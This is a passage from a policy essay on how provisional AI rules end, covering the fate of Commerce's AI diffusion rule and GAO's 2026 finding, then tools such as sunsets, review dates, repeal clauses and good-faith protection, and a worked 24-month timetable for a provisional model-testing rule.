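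In fact Commerce had not rescinded anything, because rescinding a rule requires a new one that removes the old text from the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out one consequence in its alert *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*: BIS had not explained what would happen to the controls on model weights.

BIS sent the replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). It planned to rescind parts of the diffusion rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. BIS withdrew the text on 13 March. The blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) says the reason was unclear and a revised version was likely soon, but none appeared for eight months.

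#### GAO's decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before the rule can take effect. Commerce replied that the release was only the first step in a longer process and that it told people how the department would use its discretion.

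On 12 May 2026 GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished, so it concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. But it treated the promise not to enforce the rule as a separate and final decision. GAO reasoned that agencies may set priorities among cases, but Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone, which made the promise a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

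GAO's decision does not bind the courts, but it created legal risk for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies had no legally valid exemption, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but export law did not guarantee that the argument would succeed.

The confusion also affected the debate about Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The essay in the Harvard Law Review treated the category for model weights as already gone because of the May 2025 announcement. On GAO's reading, the category was still in the Code when Commerce sent the letter, though a control on weights would not have covered remote users anyway.

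#### Its status today

BIS finally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS states in the new rule that it never enforced the old one.

| Period | Legal position of the diffusion rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | In force, but most duties not yet due | Companies had time to prepare |
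| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | In force, with most duties due | Commerce had promised not to enforce it |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Mostly rescinded | A new interim rule applies |

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for exports of chips for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips, but removed the category for model weights. To stop an American laboratory from sending a frontier model's weights abroad, Commerce would probably need to send that company a letter or issue a new rule.

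The new rule differs considerably from the streamlined framework in BIS's earlier plan. It restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The comment period closes on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to read the comments and change the rule before the deadline. Most companies will therefore have to comply with the text as it stands.

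Companies that relied on published official advice for years could also face questions about what they built. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, finds that the rule narrows but does not entirely abandon BIS's old position on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre projects were legal.

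BIS replaced the diffusion rule without testing its effects, so the public never found out whether it would have worked. For 18 months, the law required things that the responsible department had told companies to ignore.

### Tools for a clean handover

A legislature or agency can prevent most of these problems when it first writes the rule, but each tool for doing so can fail in its own way.

| Tool | What it prevents | What it can cause |
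|---|---|---|
| Sunset | An outdated rule lasting for decades | A useful rule ending by accident |
| Review date | Officials forgetting about the rule | A report that changes nothing |
| Trigger tied to the standard | A gap between the rule and the standard | A weak standard ending a stronger rule |
| Repeal clause | Two conflicting sets of duties | Companies losing legal protection overnight |
| Transition period | Companies having to switch at once | Opponents getting time to kill the new rule |
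| Good-faith protection | Penalties for following official advice | Officials granting immunity through careless advice |

#### Sunsets

Jacob Gersen makes a good case for sunset clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Lawmakers know least about a risk when it is new, so he favours deciding in stages and using the first to gather information. This is close to the option-value argument for a cheap, replaceable rule. Rebecca Kysar replies in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws make planning harder and give lobbyists another chance to influence them whenever they come up for renewal.

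The chemical programme shows both the benefit and the risk of a sunset. In 2013 government auditors estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the plants' security plans. Congress had to renew the programme to keep it running, and its 2014 law added a faster way to approve plans for lower-risk plants. Without the sunset, Congress might have left the delays alone. But the sunset later ended the programme even though nearly the whole House wanted to keep it.

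A sunset is safer if the people who must renew the rule are guaranteed a vote, which Congress could require by statute at least 60 days before the rule expires. An agency that can renew its own rule instead needs a check on renewal, such as a limit on the number of renewals or a duty to take comments before each one. The pipeline directives had no renewal limit and no comment requirement.

The sunset also has to cover the rules themselves, not just the power to adopt them. OSHA's power to adopt existing standards ended on schedule in 1973, but the limits it had already adopted stayed in force.

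#### Reviews

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few American programmes that both revise their rules as knowledge improves and work to produce that knowledge. The best-known example is the Clean Air Act's limits on common pollutants such as ozone. The EPA must review these every five years, with advice from outside scientists and evidence from a long-running research programme.

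The EPA often misses its five-year review deadline, and states or environmental groups then sue to make it act. A deadline that no one could enforce would probably be much less effective. Reviewers also need evidence, so an AI rule should require companies to keep test records and report failures.

#### Triggers and repeal

If a provisional rule ends when a standard is published, regulators don't have to guess when the committee will finish. But publication shows only that the committee agreed on a text. The regulator's 90-day veto in the American toy law suggests a better trigger. With a similar veto in an AI rule, a new standard would replace the rule without extra work by officials, unless they found the standard inadequate and objected in time.

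The trigger also needs an outer date. Without one, a stopgap can last indefinitely, as Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models may.

The diffusion rule's control on model weights was tied to the strength of open models instead of a committee's work. This would have kept BIS from restricting a capability that anyone could download. Somebody would still have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, and companies would have had good reason to dispute the decision.

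Repeal is simplest when the new text resembles the old one. TSA's July 2024 pipeline directive, *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024), "cancels and supersedes" the previous version in a single sentence, and operators could keep using their existing plans. If companies need to rebuild their testing, the old text should be repealed only after a period in which they can follow either one. Europe's duty to repeal common specifications does not provide for such a period.

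However, a long lead time can help a rule's opponents. The diffusion rule gave exporters a reasonable four months to prepare, but the next administration could abandon it before most duties applied. An agency can reduce this risk by starting low-cost duties, such as reporting, immediately and delaying only those that need new systems.

#### Protection for those who complied

American wage law has a useful model. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an employer is not liable for unpaid wages if it relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the federal wage office. The protection holds even if the office later withdraws the interpretation or a court finds it wrong.

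A similar clause in export law would have settled most of the doubts about the May 2025 press release. Such a clause should cover only written, public statements from a named official, and only what a company did before the official withdrew the statement. Otherwise an administration could excuse companies from a law indefinitely by publishing a generous interpretation. The clause should also protect companies only from penalties. If a company followed an official test and its model turned out to be dangerous, it should not be fined for using the test, but it should still have to fix the model.

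### A 24-month timetable

Suppose an AI office adopts the process version of the testing rule, which requires ten working days of tests and adds a duty to hold back a dangerous model until a safeguard works. The statute lets the office adopt one such rule without prior comment. A standards committee has promised a testing standard in month 15.

The office can work backwards from the end date. Companies need about six months to change systems, so the office has to decide on the standard by month 18. Comparing the standard with the rule takes three months, so the standard has to arrive by month 15. If it won't arrive by then, the office has to start writing its own replacement by month 12, because the ordinary procedure takes nine to twelve months.

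| Month | What the office does | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publishes the rule, its reasons, its estimates of risk and cost, and an end date in month 24 | Name a contact |
| 1 | Starts enforcing the rule | Test new models and report results |
| 2 | Closes the comment period | Send in comments by this date |
| 8 | Issues a final version that answers the comments, with the same end date | Adjust their testing |
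| 12 | Checks the committee's progress and starts its own replacement if needed | Comment on any replacement |
| 15 | Receives the standard and compares it with the rule | Study the standard |
| 18 | Accepts the standard, wholly or partly, or rejects it with reasons | May follow either text if the office accepts it |
| 24 | Ends the provisional rule | Follow the standard |

The final version in month 8 is worth issuing even though the rule will end 16 months later. It lets officials respond to the comments while they can still change the numbers, and it gives the rule some protection if a court later finds fault with how it was first issued.

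At the month 12 check, the office should give more weight to the stage a draft has reached than to the committee's promises. Europe's standard on quality management was adopted nearly six months after its public enquiry ended. If the testing standard has not completed its enquiry by month 12, it will probably not be ready before month 18.

#### If the standard is late again

Suppose the committee announces in month 12 that it now needs until month 30. The office proposes an ordinary rule that month, takes comments for 60 days and publishes the final text in month 22, so that the new rule can replace the provisional one in month 24. The new rule ends six months after the office accepts a standard, or in month 48 at the latest. Companies on the committee gain little by stalling, because a rule will apply whether or not they finish.

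The office may also be late in replacing the provisional rule, so the statute could let it extend the rule once, for six months, if it publishes its reasons. After month 30, the duty to hold back a dangerous model would lapse unless the legislature renewed it, because a duty that can keep a product off the market should not continue through inaction. The duties to test and report would continue for up to five years from the start, because they burden developers less and the office needs the results to write a better rule.

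Under this split, a developer could report a dangerous ability and still release the model if the duty to hold it back lapses. The legislature would at least know about the danger when deciding whether to renew that duty. If everything lapsed together, the legislature would have to decide without new test results.

A complete lapse would also be expensive to reverse. Suppose the base-case rule from the break-even test lapses for three months, and restarting it costs a third of the original $3 million because staff have left and companies have dropped their procedures. The public loses $0.6 million in benefits and $1 million in restart costs. The total of $1.6 million equals eight months of the rule's net gain.

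#### If the standard is weaker

The standard might arrive on time but require only five working days of testing, and only in a chat window. It would look weaker than the rule, but the office shouldn't reject it for that reason alone, since the rule's ten days was a guess.

By month 18, the office has 17 months of test results. If five laboratories each release a frontier model every 49 days, they would have reported on about 50 models. In a hypothetical case, testers found dangerous behaviour in six of these models. They found it in four of them within the first five days, using a chat window, and in the other two only when they ran several copies of the model with internet access.

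These results suggest that five days of testing may be enough, but that testing only in chat is not. The office could accept the standard's length of testing and keep its own sentence about testing a model in the settings where customers will use it, much as the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission did with toy chests.

Six cases are weak evidence, and testers who know they have ten days may work differently from testers who have five. The records also won't include a danger that every tester missed. To look for such dangers, the office should check whether the standard's method would have found the abilities that developers reported after release. Someone other than the rule's drafter should make the comparison.

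If the standard is weak throughout, the office has to reject it in month 18 and write its own rule. That rule would be ready between months 27 and 30, which the single six-month extension would just cover. The office can save time by starting a draft in month 15 if the first reading goes badly.

#### If a new government dislikes the rule

An election in month 10 could cause the same confusion as the diffusion rule did. The statute could let a new government suspend the provisional rule for up to 90 days by publishing a notice, and protect companies that relied on the notice. If the government published a proposal to repeal or change the rule within those 90 days, the suspension could continue for at most nine more months while it took comments and made a final decision. Otherwise the rule would apply again on day 91, a date companies would know from the start.
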